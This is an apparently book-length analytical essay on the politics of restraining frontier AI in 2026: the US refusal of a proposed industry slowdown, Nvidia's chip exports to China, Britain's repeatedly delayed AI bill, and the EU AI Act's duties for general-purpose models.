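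The administration had moved a little in two weeks, from calling the danger a hoax to endorsing outside evaluation, but it had not accepted any binding measure. On antitrust, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both regulation and an exemption. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming and offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. His department was reportedly considering new guidance. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still carried a debate over whether the companies needed special protection.

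| What Amodei asked for | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Independent evaluators inside every frontier company | Anthropic and OpenAI have admitted some voluntarily; no federal law requires them |
| Common limits on the pace of progress | None |
| A limited antitrust exemption | None; the Justice Department offers meetings |
| Agreement with China | Talks, but no published limits |

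The companies did more than the government required. OpenAI cancelled the release of a model, Astra 6.1, that failed its safety tests, and Altman postponed the company's share offering, saying the company had to be able to make safety decisions with confidence. Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an additional evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative. These steps cost money, but none commits a company to a slower pace. Even if an evaluator reports that development is moving too fast, it may have no power to slow it.

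### China as the stated reason

Trump's main stated reason for refusing was rivalry with China, and Beijing's reaction lent that reason some support. Mint's *US market crash* reported that China dismissed the warnings as "fearmongering". The state-run Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. If Trump expected China to keep going, he had reason to refuse a limit that bound only American companies.

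But Amodei had tried to answer that concern. An official who cared mainly about the lead could have accepted the tighter chip controls and bargained over how much to slow down. Trump said on September 29 that the United States was "leading by a lot". If so, the reasoning of Roussel and colleagues implies that it could slow down with less risk.

Sacks's reply is even harder to explain by fear of China. He warned that Beijing was unlikely to join a global agreement, but he also invited the two leading companies to slow down. Someone who believed that slower frontier development would let China win would not have done that. Perhaps he was confident that they would refuse. Taken at his word, though, he objected more to the government's involvement than to slower progress.

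### The economy and the stock market

Trump talked about money almost as readily as about China. In the call with Huang, he said data centres "make states wealthy" and complained about states that refused permits. He called AI "the oil of the next 20, 25 years", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks*. Sacks had reportedly been more explicit in November 2025, writing that AI investment accounted for half of GDP growth and that a reversal would risk a recession.

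These remarks are better evidence of structural power than anything officials said about the June order. They also suggest that Trump saw little difference between slowing research and halting construction. He attacked critics of AI and critics of data centres as part of one conspiracy, although Amodei had not asked anyone to stop building data centres. Slower progress might not have reduced sales much. Ben Barringer, an analyst at the investment firm Quilter Cheviot, told LBC that demand for AI still far exceeded supply (*Tech stocks fall after calls for AI development to slow*).

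Investors were more worried, and chip stocks fell sharply on September 14, the first day of American trading after the essay. Shares in SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell more than 10% in Tokyo, while some software stocks rose because slower AI progress might spare those companies competition, according to International Business Times' *Global Tech Stocks Tumble as AI Leaders' Slowdown Warnings Spook Investors*.

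CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* reported that the wider market fell only slightly, with the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, down 0.6% in early trading. That is less than a tenth of the 7% fall that Econbrowser estimated would have kept household wealth from growing in 2026. Investors also expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that week, so the essay was not the only cause. Because Trump had rejected the proposal the day before, prices mostly reflected the chance of a voluntary slowdown.

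A much larger fall came after the midterms, on November 5, when investors feared that the Democrats' victory would stall data centre construction. The companies in the technology-dominated Nasdaq 100 were on course to lose more than $2 trillion in value, according to The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026).

| | September 14 | November 5 |
|---|---|---|
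| What investors feared | A slower pace of AI development | Delays to data centres |
| Nvidia | −3.4% | −9% |
| Advanced Micro Devices | As much as −6.5% | −15% |
| Alphabet, Google's parent | Rose | −2% |

Higher interest rates and worries about smaller companies' debts also contributed to the November fall. The fall cannot have caused the refusal, which came seven weeks earlier. But it shows that an official would have had good reason to worry about investors, because they reacted to the expectation of a law before one had passed. Block's theory of business confidence describes this kind of reaction.

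The fall in shares would matter less to growth than its size suggests. At Knightley's figure of 1.5 cents of spending for each dollar of wealth, a lasting loss of $2 trillion, borne entirely by American households, would have cut spending by $30 billion a year, or about 0.1% of GDP. Lost construction could be more serious. Analysts at UBS estimated that possible building pauses threatened around 30% of the data-centre capacity due to open in 2028.

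### Chipmakers and investors against a slowdown

Nvidia had an obvious interest in the outcome. When a company such as Microsoft buys $10 billion less computing equipment, its suppliers lose $10 billion in sales, but Microsoft can spend the money on something else. Investors seem to have reasoned this way on September 14. Roytburg's *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (2026) reports that Nvidia's stock fell that day, while Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose.

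Commercial interest does not predict everyone's position. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta played down the danger, as Huang did, even though Meta's shares had risen on the prospect of a slowdown. Musk supported the slowdown although his own AI company was trying to catch up with the leaders.

Huang had access to Trump. Arab News describes him and Sacks as Trump's advisers on AI, and Trump seated Huang at his right at the White House lunch. But the phone call did not persuade Trump to reject the slowdown, because Trump made the call himself a day after rejecting it. He had also dismissed fears of extinction two days before Amodei's essay appeared. Any influence Huang or Sacks had on the decision must have come earlier.

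Musk's experience fits the view that executives succeed with Trump when they push in the direction he already prefers. In May, Musk reportedly helped persuade Trump to postpone the order on AI oversight. In September, he asked for more restraint and got none, though he still had enough standing to sit next to Trump at lunch. However, two requests from one person are a small sample, and postponing an order is easier than designing a slowdown.

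### Were the companies asking for themselves?

Many people distrusted the companies' motives, whatever their party or views on regulation. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) criticised the request on anti-monopoly grounds and called the exemption a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares Amodei's worry about commercial races but objects to letting the industry police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to rules written by a few large companies "behind an antitrust waiver".

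Critics had reasons to doubt the companies' motives. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a slowdown would help whoever was ahead when it began. The American Conservative adds that METR, the evaluator Amodei recommended, received some of its funding from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. But Anthropic also told prospective investors that its technology could pose existential risks, a warning unlikely to raise its share price. OpenAI's cancelled release is also hard to explain as a plan to hold back rivals, though Sacks would answer that unreliable models are bad for business anyway.

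Suspicion of the companies better explains why the White House refused an exemption than why it refused every other binding measure. If officials think the companies want to choose their own inspector, the government can appoint a different one, and it can limit strict rules to the largest firms if those rules would ruin small ones. Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, who enforced antitrust law under President Biden, opposed an exemption but not restraint. Khan argued that existing laws already covered dangerous and untested products.

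Trump expressed the suspicion in an unusual way, asking when industry leaders had ever requested regulation that would bankrupt them and concluding that the danger was a hoax. If he believed this, he would have put the harm avoided in the decision rule close to zero, and even a small downside to a slowdown would have made him refuse. His disbelief would then explain the decision without any concern about China, the economy or Nvidia. The belief also suits a president who wants growth and dislikes regulation, and his public remarks cannot show whether the belief or those preferences came first. The June order at least shows that his administration took one specific danger seriously when Amazon brought it a working example.

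### A divided industry and an unwritten bill

The refusal shows that the leading AI laboratories cannot get whatever they ask for, but not that business as a whole lacks power, because there were companies on both sides of the question. Agreeing to the slowdown would have disappointed Nvidia, the most valuable company in the world. In the bank rescues that Woll studied, divisions within the banking industry weakened governments. Here, divisions within the AI industry let Trump choose which companies to please, and he could satisfy the larger share of the industry's investors by doing nothing.

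Even the slowdown's supporters disagreed on details. OpenAI endorsed it, but the company's lobbyist did not think the companies needed a waiver to discuss safety. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had also helped fund Leading the Future's campaign for light regulation. Altman's statements and Brockman's funding could have led a member of Congress to opposite conclusions about what OpenAI wanted.

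An essay is also a weak form of lobbying. To get a law passed, a company normally supplies draft wording, finds sponsors, counts votes and makes clear which legislators it will reward. Amodei's essay set out principles but included no bill text for Congress to vote on and no figure for how slow development should be. A company risks little by endorsing a principle when it expects the government to refuse. If the companies expected a refusal, their September request is a poor measure of what they could have won by trying harder.

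Besides making public statements, the companies approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026). But an exemption would only allow companies to slow down, not require them to. Anthropic's October draft, the one detailed bill known to have come from a supporter of the slowdown, offered the government only a hard-to-use power to block models. No company is known to have lobbied for a bill that limited the pace of training.

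## Selling AI chips to China

In September 2026, Trump named China as the reason for refusing a slowdown, but the refusal also suited many investors and Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed the slowdown. The two motives are easier to tell apart in chip exports, because Nvidia earns money on every chip it sells to China, while a government that cared only about the race would keep advanced chips from China and accept the lost sales.

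Chip controls slow Chinese developers rather than American ones, so they don't restrain frontier development in the United States, but they can cost American companies a lot of business. Before the controls tightened, Nvidia had about 95% of China's market for advanced chips, and China supplied 13% of its revenue (Khaleej Times, *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms*, 2026). Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, estimates that the market the company has left behind is worth about $100 billion a year (Cameron, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*, 2026).

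### From a ban to a 25% fee

The Biden administration began the current controls on October 7, 2022, and updated them a year later. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips for China, including the H20, that stayed within the limits. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the administration added the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended licensing for advanced chips to the whole world (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025). In May, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule.

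Trump was at first stricter than Biden on Nvidia's H20 chip. In April 2025, his administration stopped sales to China by requiring a licence. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and parts it could no longer use, according to a summary of its accounts by Game Industry Library (2025). The administration reversed its decision three months later, and in August Trump announced that Nvidia would give the U.S. 15% of its H20 revenue from China. NPR's *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15% of its H20 chip* (2025) reports that he had asked for 20% and Huang had bargained him down. Trump called the H20 "obsolete" and said he wanted Nvidia to "pay us as a country something" for releasing it.

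On December 8, 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which is roughly six times as powerful as the H20. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, told Congress that Trump first asked for 50% of the sales revenue for the US government, Huang suggested 15%, and they settled on 25%. Nvidia's two newer generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, remained barred from sale to China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned the H200 decision into a rule in January 2026. The bureau, which is the Commerce Department's export-control office, had presumed that it would refuse such licences. It now judges each application separately, on several conditions:

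- The exporter may ship to China at most half as many of a given chip as it has shipped to customers in the United States.
- The exports must not delay any American order.
- The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they leave for China.

Chinese companies could also rent American chips in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. Another rule, announced on November 16, 2026, requires a licence to ship advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that provides large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold given in Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) works out at about 570 of the fastest chips that the January rule allows. The November rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule.

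| Date | What the rule covered | Decision | Government's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Most advanced chips | Licence required | None |
| April 2025 | H20 | Licence required; sales stop | None |
| July–August 2025 | H20 | Sales allowed | 15% |
| December 2025–January 2026 | H200 | Case-by-case approval | 25% |
| November 2026 | Chips in foreign data centres serving Chinese companies | Licence required | None |

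### What the government earns

The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government needed another way to collect its 25%. Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, had warned the company that it could not legally just hand over part of its profits, according to a Democratic congressman quoted in The New Republic's *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Confirms Trump Put Our National Security for Sale*. The administration used an import tariff instead, as HotHardware's *Trump Outlines 25% Tariff On Advanced AMD And NVIDIA AI Chips* describes. Factories in Taiwan make the chips, which must pass through the United States for testing on their way to China. The tariff applies when they arrive in the United States, but chips that stay to supply American data centres are exempt.

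The US government has earned little from these deals. Nvidia made about $60 million from the licensed H20s, so a 15% share would be $9 million. Its licensed sales to China reached $2.4 billion in the three months to October 25, 2026, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). A 25% share of that would be $600 million, about as much as the federal government collects in revenue in an hour.

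Officials could have expected much more when they made the decision. Chinese companies had ordered over two million H200s at around $27,000 each, according to Asia Financial's *China Puts Strict Curbs on Purchases of Nvidia's H200 Chips*. Selling two million chips would have brought Nvidia $54 billion and the government $13.5 billion, only about a day's federal revenue.

Owning shares gives a government a broader interest in a company than a fee does. In August 2025, the federal government took about 10% of the American chipmaker Intel in exchange for $8.9 billion of funding it had already promised the company. Trump said in December 2026 that he had thought about taking a stake in Nvidia too. If the government owned 10% of Nvidia and a new export control cut the company's value by $100 billion, the government would lose $10 billion on paper, far more than the H200 fee has raised. A limit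 on AI training could cause the same kind of loss, whereas the fee only gives officials a reason to favour sales to China.

Trump also has a personal interest, since he holds millions of dollars of Nvidia stock. The White House says outside institutions manage his investments independently and denies any conflict, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*.

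### How Nvidia defeated one bill and may lose to three

In October 2025, the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act as part of the annual defence bill. The act would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American customers before exporting them to China, and to certify that no American orders were waiting (Mondaq, *"America First" For AI Chips*).

Huang met Trump and a group of Republican senators on December 3. He argued that export restrictions had not slowed China and that Chinese buyers would no longer accept weakened chips, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). On December 7, congressional negotiators published a final defence bill without the GAIN AI Act, and on December 8 Trump approved H200 sales to China.

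In *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Eastland attributes the bill's removal to a lobbying campaign that Nvidia led and the White House supported. Senator Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican behind the bill, later said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it.

Nvidia also pledged $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom. Huang told Congress that the White House had asked for the money. Documents date the pledge to October 2025, after the H20 licences and before the H200 decision. IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA CEO Says White House Asked for $25M Ballroom Gift* (2026) notes that no public evidence shows Nvidia got either decision in exchange for the pledge.

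Many Republicans opposed the sales. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, objected that the H200 was generations ahead of anything China could make. Despite White House opposition, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 in January 2026 for the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress more control over chip exports (Roll Call, 2026). The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, dismissed one criticism of the bill as Nvidia's "lobbying talking points" (Newsmax, *GOP Rift*, 2026).

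The bill made little further progress until Nvidia became front-page news. On November 12, Huang resigned after admitting to an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for smuggling Nvidia chips. American officials suspect her of links to Chinese intelligence, which Huang says he does not believe. Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied it to do so.

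By December 4, congressional leaders had agreed to add three bills to the next defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-level chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips, and the Match Act would press allies to stop selling chipmaking machines to China. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so all three will probably become law.

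This history fits Culpepper's account of quiet politics. Nvidia won in 2025, when the dispute was over one technical provision in a very large bill, and was losing a year later, when senators questioned its chief executive on national television. But the 42–2 vote came nine months before the scandal broke, so publicity probably helped a majority that already existed.

Nvidia's likely defeat over the AI Overwatch Act would also be limited, because the Act would mostly turn Trump's stated policy into law. Trump has repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell chips, and the Act's ban starts with that generation, one above the H200.

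### Can sales keep China dependent?

David Sacks argued for keeping China on American chips, including Nvidia's H200. The argument is that if Chinese laboratories can buy Nvidia's chips, they will keep writing software for them, and Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei will lose the customers and income they need to catch up. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of export controls, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

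*Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a Townhall article by a former congressman, compares AI chips to commercial satellites. In 1998, Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts. The article warns that the same is happening with chips, citing Huawei's shipments of 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

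However, Huawei's growth is poor evidence against the American controls, because the United States was approving H200 exports for nearly all of those six months. The Chinese government kept the chips out. It had already blocked purchases of the H20 from around August 2025. In January 2026, Chinese officials told companies not to buy the H200 unless necessary and told customs officers not to let it in. By mid-May, the United States had cleared about ten Chinese buyers, but none had received a chip.

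Beijing relented a little in July, when it planned to let leading AI companies buy a limited number of Nvidia H200s, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reports that in August China approved its first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent under such licences, but that each company had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland. Nvidia stopped shipping the chips in November without explaining why.

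The American fee may have made Beijing more suspicious. The chips passed through the United States so that the US government could collect its 25%. Chinese officials reportedly worried that the chips could contain hidden vulnerabilities as a result, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI* (2026).

China's resistance supports half of Sacks's argument, because Beijing would have little reason to protect Huawei from Nvidia unless it thought access to better chips would hold Huawei back. But a government that fears dependence can ration purchases, which makes the plan fail. Analysts cited in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought Beijing wanted to ease a temporary shortage of chips for training models while still aiming for self-sufficiency. That is bad for the United States, because China gets help where its own chips are weakest and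 keeps the rest of its market for Huawei.

Sacks said in January that China was rejecting the H200, according to a headline cited in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026). The administration kept approving exports for months afterwards.

### How much computing power China gained

The Commerce Department approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports these figures from licensing data that Mast's committee released. Huawei would take about nine months to ship that many chips at its early 2026 pace. Counting every chip equally probably understates the American ones, since the H200 is considered far more efficient than Huawei's chips for training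 large models.

China received far fewer AI chips than the United States approved. In July, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived. Nvidia made $2.4 billion in licensed sales the next quarter. If all of that came from H200s at $27,000 each, it sold about 89,000 chips, a little under a third of what Huawei ships in a quarter. That many would add usefully to China's computing power but would not close the gap with the United States.

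According to a widely reported figure from Reuters, around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. At $27,000 each, they would be worth about $16 billion, many times the sales that Nvidia has disclosed. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of those chips as sold, or the figure is too high.

### Huang's testimony on smuggling

None of these figures includes smuggled chips. On December 3, 2026, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He blamed a complicated supply chain. Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which sell finished machines to data centres and cloud companies, and Huang said the smuggling happens among "our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). He denied that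 Nvidia had knowingly diverted chips or broken export law.

Huang had been less definite in a private House interview two days earlier, when he said he had seen reports of smuggling. He answered "I do not recall" or "I don't know" 260 times by the committees' count, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026). He said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled its chips, but had stopped selling to the company after some inspections were blocked. The Justice Department is also investigating.

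Nvidia has changed its position on chip tracking. It belonged to an industry group that said tracking was untested and might not be feasible. Days before the hearing, the company announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to run Nvidia software that can locate chips for government audits. This suggests that the earlier objection was based more on cost or customer relations than on engineering. However, software that a cooperative customer installs is easier to build than a tracker that a smuggler can't remove.

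Enforcement is another sign of how much a government cares about denying technology to a rival, and the US record is mixed. In February 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, fined the American company Applied Materials about $252 million, the legal maximum, for illegally shipping chipmaking equipment to China, according to the bureau's *News and Updates*. But according to Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*, the government also approved the sale of 150,000 chips to Tencent, which the Pentagon had listed since January 2025 as a company linked to China's military. Teter reportedly said he knew of no checks on where the H200s went after delivery.

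### Business, revenue, trade or strategy

Business influence explains the H200 decision better than it explains the policy as a whole. A government that did whatever Nvidia wanted would not have stopped H20 sales in April 2025, kept Blackwells out of China or restricted foreign data centres. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the data-centre rule could cost Nvidia $44–62 billion in revenue next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia replied that the rule would not affect its total revenue, because other customers were waiting for the chips. If Nvidia is right, the government could be strict with China with little harm to the American economy, and the rule is weaker evidence that it will accept economic losses than the Jefferies estimate suggests.

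The desire for revenue explains the terms of the deals but probably not the decisions to allow sales, because a government that mainly wanted money would have sold the most valuable chips. Trump suggested in August 2025 that he might allow a weakened Blackwell for a 30–50% cut, but he never allowed it. The fee still undermines the official security case, because a $27,000 chip is equally useful to a Chinese laboratory whether or not the US Treasury gets $6,750 of the price.

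Trade bargaining clearly affected some export controls. In November 2025, the administration suspended a rule that extended its trade blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies, after talks in which China suspended limits on rare-earth exports, according to Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025). A month later, Trump presented the H200 sales as an agreement with China's president, Xi Jinping, but if the sales were a concession, Xi's government showed little interest in accepting it. The administration also issued the data-centre rule three days before Trump was due to meet Xi, which suggests it wasn't trying to protect the trade truce, unless it wanted the rule as something to bargain with.

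Strategy explains the limit on which chips Nvidia may sell. It could also explain the H200 sales if officials believed in keeping China dependent on American chips, but the timing counts against this. The administration is unlikely to have stopped H20 sales in April 2025 if it already held that view. It allowed them again after Huang had publicly called export controls "a failure" and lobbied for their removal. Huang may have had a good argument, but officials kept acting on it after China had begun rejecting the chips.

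Trump probably kept Nvidia's best chips from China because of the rivalry between the two countries, and allowed sales of the next best because Nvidia lobbied for them. He was therefore willing to give up some of America's advantage in computing power when a company asked him to. That makes it harder to believe that he refused a slowdown nine months later only because he feared losing the race.

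## Britain and the European Union

If governments avoided restraint mainly because they feared losing the AI race, Britain and the European Union should be among the strictest, because neither has a lead to lose. They could still lose investment or access to American models if they passed a strict law.

### Three years without a British AI bill

In November 2023, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted the first international AI safety summit. The United States, China and 26 other countries signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. That same month, an official confirmed that Britain planned no AI-specific law, according to Research Professional News' *Government official admits there will be no AI bill*. Two years later, Sunak still thought that "the right thing to do here is not to regulate", according to a column in Mint. By then he was a paid adviser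 to Anthropic and Microsoft and had pledged his salary to charity. Those jobs can't explain his position, because he had already taken it in office.

The Labour Party won the July 2024 election after promising "binding regulation" of the companies building the most powerful models. In its first King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans for new laws, the government said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", according to Harbottle & Lewis' *The King's Speech and the AI Bill*. Ministers then postponed the legislation repeatedly.

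| Date | What happened to the AI bill |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | The government says it will seek legislation |
| March 2025 | The expected date passes without a bill |
| October 2025 | The bill waits for the next King's Speech at the earliest |
| May 2026 | The King's Speech leaves it out |
| November 2026 | The government declines to commit to one |

The dates up to October 2025 come from Chambers' *UK AI Bill loading… considerations for in-house counsel* (2025). IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* contrasts the absence of an AI bill from the May 2026 King's Speech with Labour's manifesto. According to DLA Piper's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026), the speech did include a bill to let companies test new products, including AI, in controlled settings.

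Andy Burnham, who replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in 2026, has talked about the danger far more than Starmer did. He gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat in the cabinet. On November 30, he told a parliamentary committee that the world was at a "tipping point", according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). But his government has not introduced an AI bill either. It told Parliament's human rights committee that it would keep the law under review, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*.

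Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that Narayan argued against a bill by claiming Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacked the data centres and energy to build it and copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, said this overstated the law. Copyright owners can sue a developer who copies their work without permission, but that is different from a ban on training.

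A restriction on training that applies only within one country is also easy to avoid, and may only move the training abroad. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, a London company, in Britain for copying its photographs to train an image generator. Getty dropped that claim after accepting that it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

Members of Parliament have proposed much stronger measures. In November 2026, the House of Commons business committee called for a regulator that could pause dangerous training and prohibit releases, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Those powers would reach the third and fourth rungs of restraint. Alex Sobel, a Labour member, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, but it has little chance of passing without government support, according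 to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

Britain's nearest thing to a frontier AI law is a clause the government proposed in October for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) describes it as a broad power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models. Jack Miller's *Cyber security* describes a much narrower power to gather information after someone loses control of an AI agent. When a member of Parliament asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to answer her in writing.

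Smith worries that regulation will delay access to models, while Miller's company monitors AI agents and could gain from stricter rules. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government will settle the details of the clause in later regulations, so neither can know how strict it will be. Howse (2026) reports in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were also considering powers to restrict access to AI systems that threaten national security.

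### The £31 billion of American pledges

During Trump's state visit in September 2025, American technology companies promised to invest £31 billion in Britain, including £22 billion from Microsoft and £5 billion from Google. The total, spread over several years, is about 1% of Britain's annual output. The two governments also signed a non-binding agreement to cooperate on technology.

The first delay to the AI bill came at least six months before the pledges, so they can't have caused it. But a government that hopes for investment may drop a rule before anyone promises money, as Lindblom's theory predicts. In February 2025, The Guardian reported that ministers had held back the bill to align with the Trump administration. They may have wanted investment, feared tariffs or seen no point in a law that Washington opposed. No public evidence shows that a company made its pledge conditional on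 the government dropping the bill.

Britain's leniency towards the companies did not protect it from trade disputes. In December 2025, the United States suspended its technology agreement with Britain, reportedly over Britain's digital services tax and food standards.

### Testing by consent

Britain relies instead on its AI Security Institute, which Sunak founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The institute tests powerful models before release and, according to Narayan's *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), employs over a hundred technical experts. In October 2026, the government promised it another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The Associated Press estimates that its annual budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart.

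The institute can't require a company to hand over a model or delay a launch, so its work doesn't count as restraint. American companies have continued to give it early access, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Sunak treats this access as evidence that Britain doesn't need a law. The arrangement gives officials information that most governments lack, but past cooperation is weak evidence of what a company would do if a bad test result threatened an important release.

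On December 6, an interviewer asked the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, whether the government could make such testing compulsory. The head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had just suggested that developers must allow it. Reynolds replied that Britain might lose its access to frontier models if it passed a law, according to Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*. Six days earlier, Burnham's office had released his remark that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments" (Cyprus Mail, *Burnham to highlight 'huge risks' of frontier AI*, 2026).

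Reynolds was describing structural power that comes from a product Britain uses rather than from investment it hosts. The business committee calculated that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, and much of that gain would require good models. Like HSBC in 2008, American AI companies earn most of their money elsewhere, so they could refuse the British government and still keep most of their income.

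A company's threat to leave is more believable in a smaller market. Suppose, using invented figures, that a testing law would cost a company $500 million a year, and that the company makes an annual profit of $300 million in Britain and $2 billion in the European Union. It would leave Britain rather than comply, but it would obey the same law in the Union. A cost of $500 million is probably far too high for a test that companies already accept voluntarily. The cost would be large only if the regulator could delay or block important releases.

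Evidence of lost access is limited. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union. Smith blames regulation, but the figure for Britain, which had no frontier AI law, was only four percentage points lower. Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in Britain and made its terms fairer to consumers there, according to the competition regulator. That change presumably cost Meta little, so it doesn't show that Meta would accept a delay.

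The clearest loss of access came in June 2026, when a US Commerce Department order cut British users off from Anthropic's best models. No British law had provoked the order. Avoiding regulation might please AI companies, but it can't guarantee that the US government will let them sell abroad.

### What the AI Act requires

The European Union has a much stricter law. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. Every provider of such a model must:

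- keep technical documentation for regulators;
- give companies that build products on the model the information they need;
- have a policy for complying with European copyright law;
- publish a summary of the material used for training.

Developers of freely available open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their models pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of any model that poses systemic risk must also test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks they find. They must report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed a voluntary code of practice that sets out ways to comply, but Meta refused.

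Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the Union's executive, has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales, or €15 million if that is more. If sales continued for a year at their pace in the third quarter of 2026, the maximum fine would be about $1.2 billion for OpenAI and $2 billion for Anthropic, over a thousand times California's maximum for one violation.

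The power to withdraw a model puts the Act on the third rung of restraint, which none of the American state laws reached.

### Mistral and Aleph Alpha

Three of the Union's largest governments, France, Germany and Italy, tried to remove binding rules for these models in November 2023, near the end of negotiations on the Act. They proposed that developers follow codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first. They wanted binding law to cover particular uses of AI rather than the underlying models.

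France had Mistral, which was a few months old, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. Both companies lobbied against strict rules for models. One of Mistral's advisers, Cédric O, had been France's digital minister until 2022 and owned shares in the company. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) lists favourable rules and the promotion of "national champions" among the ways states strengthen AI companies. France and Germany fit that description well, but Italy had no comparable company to protect.

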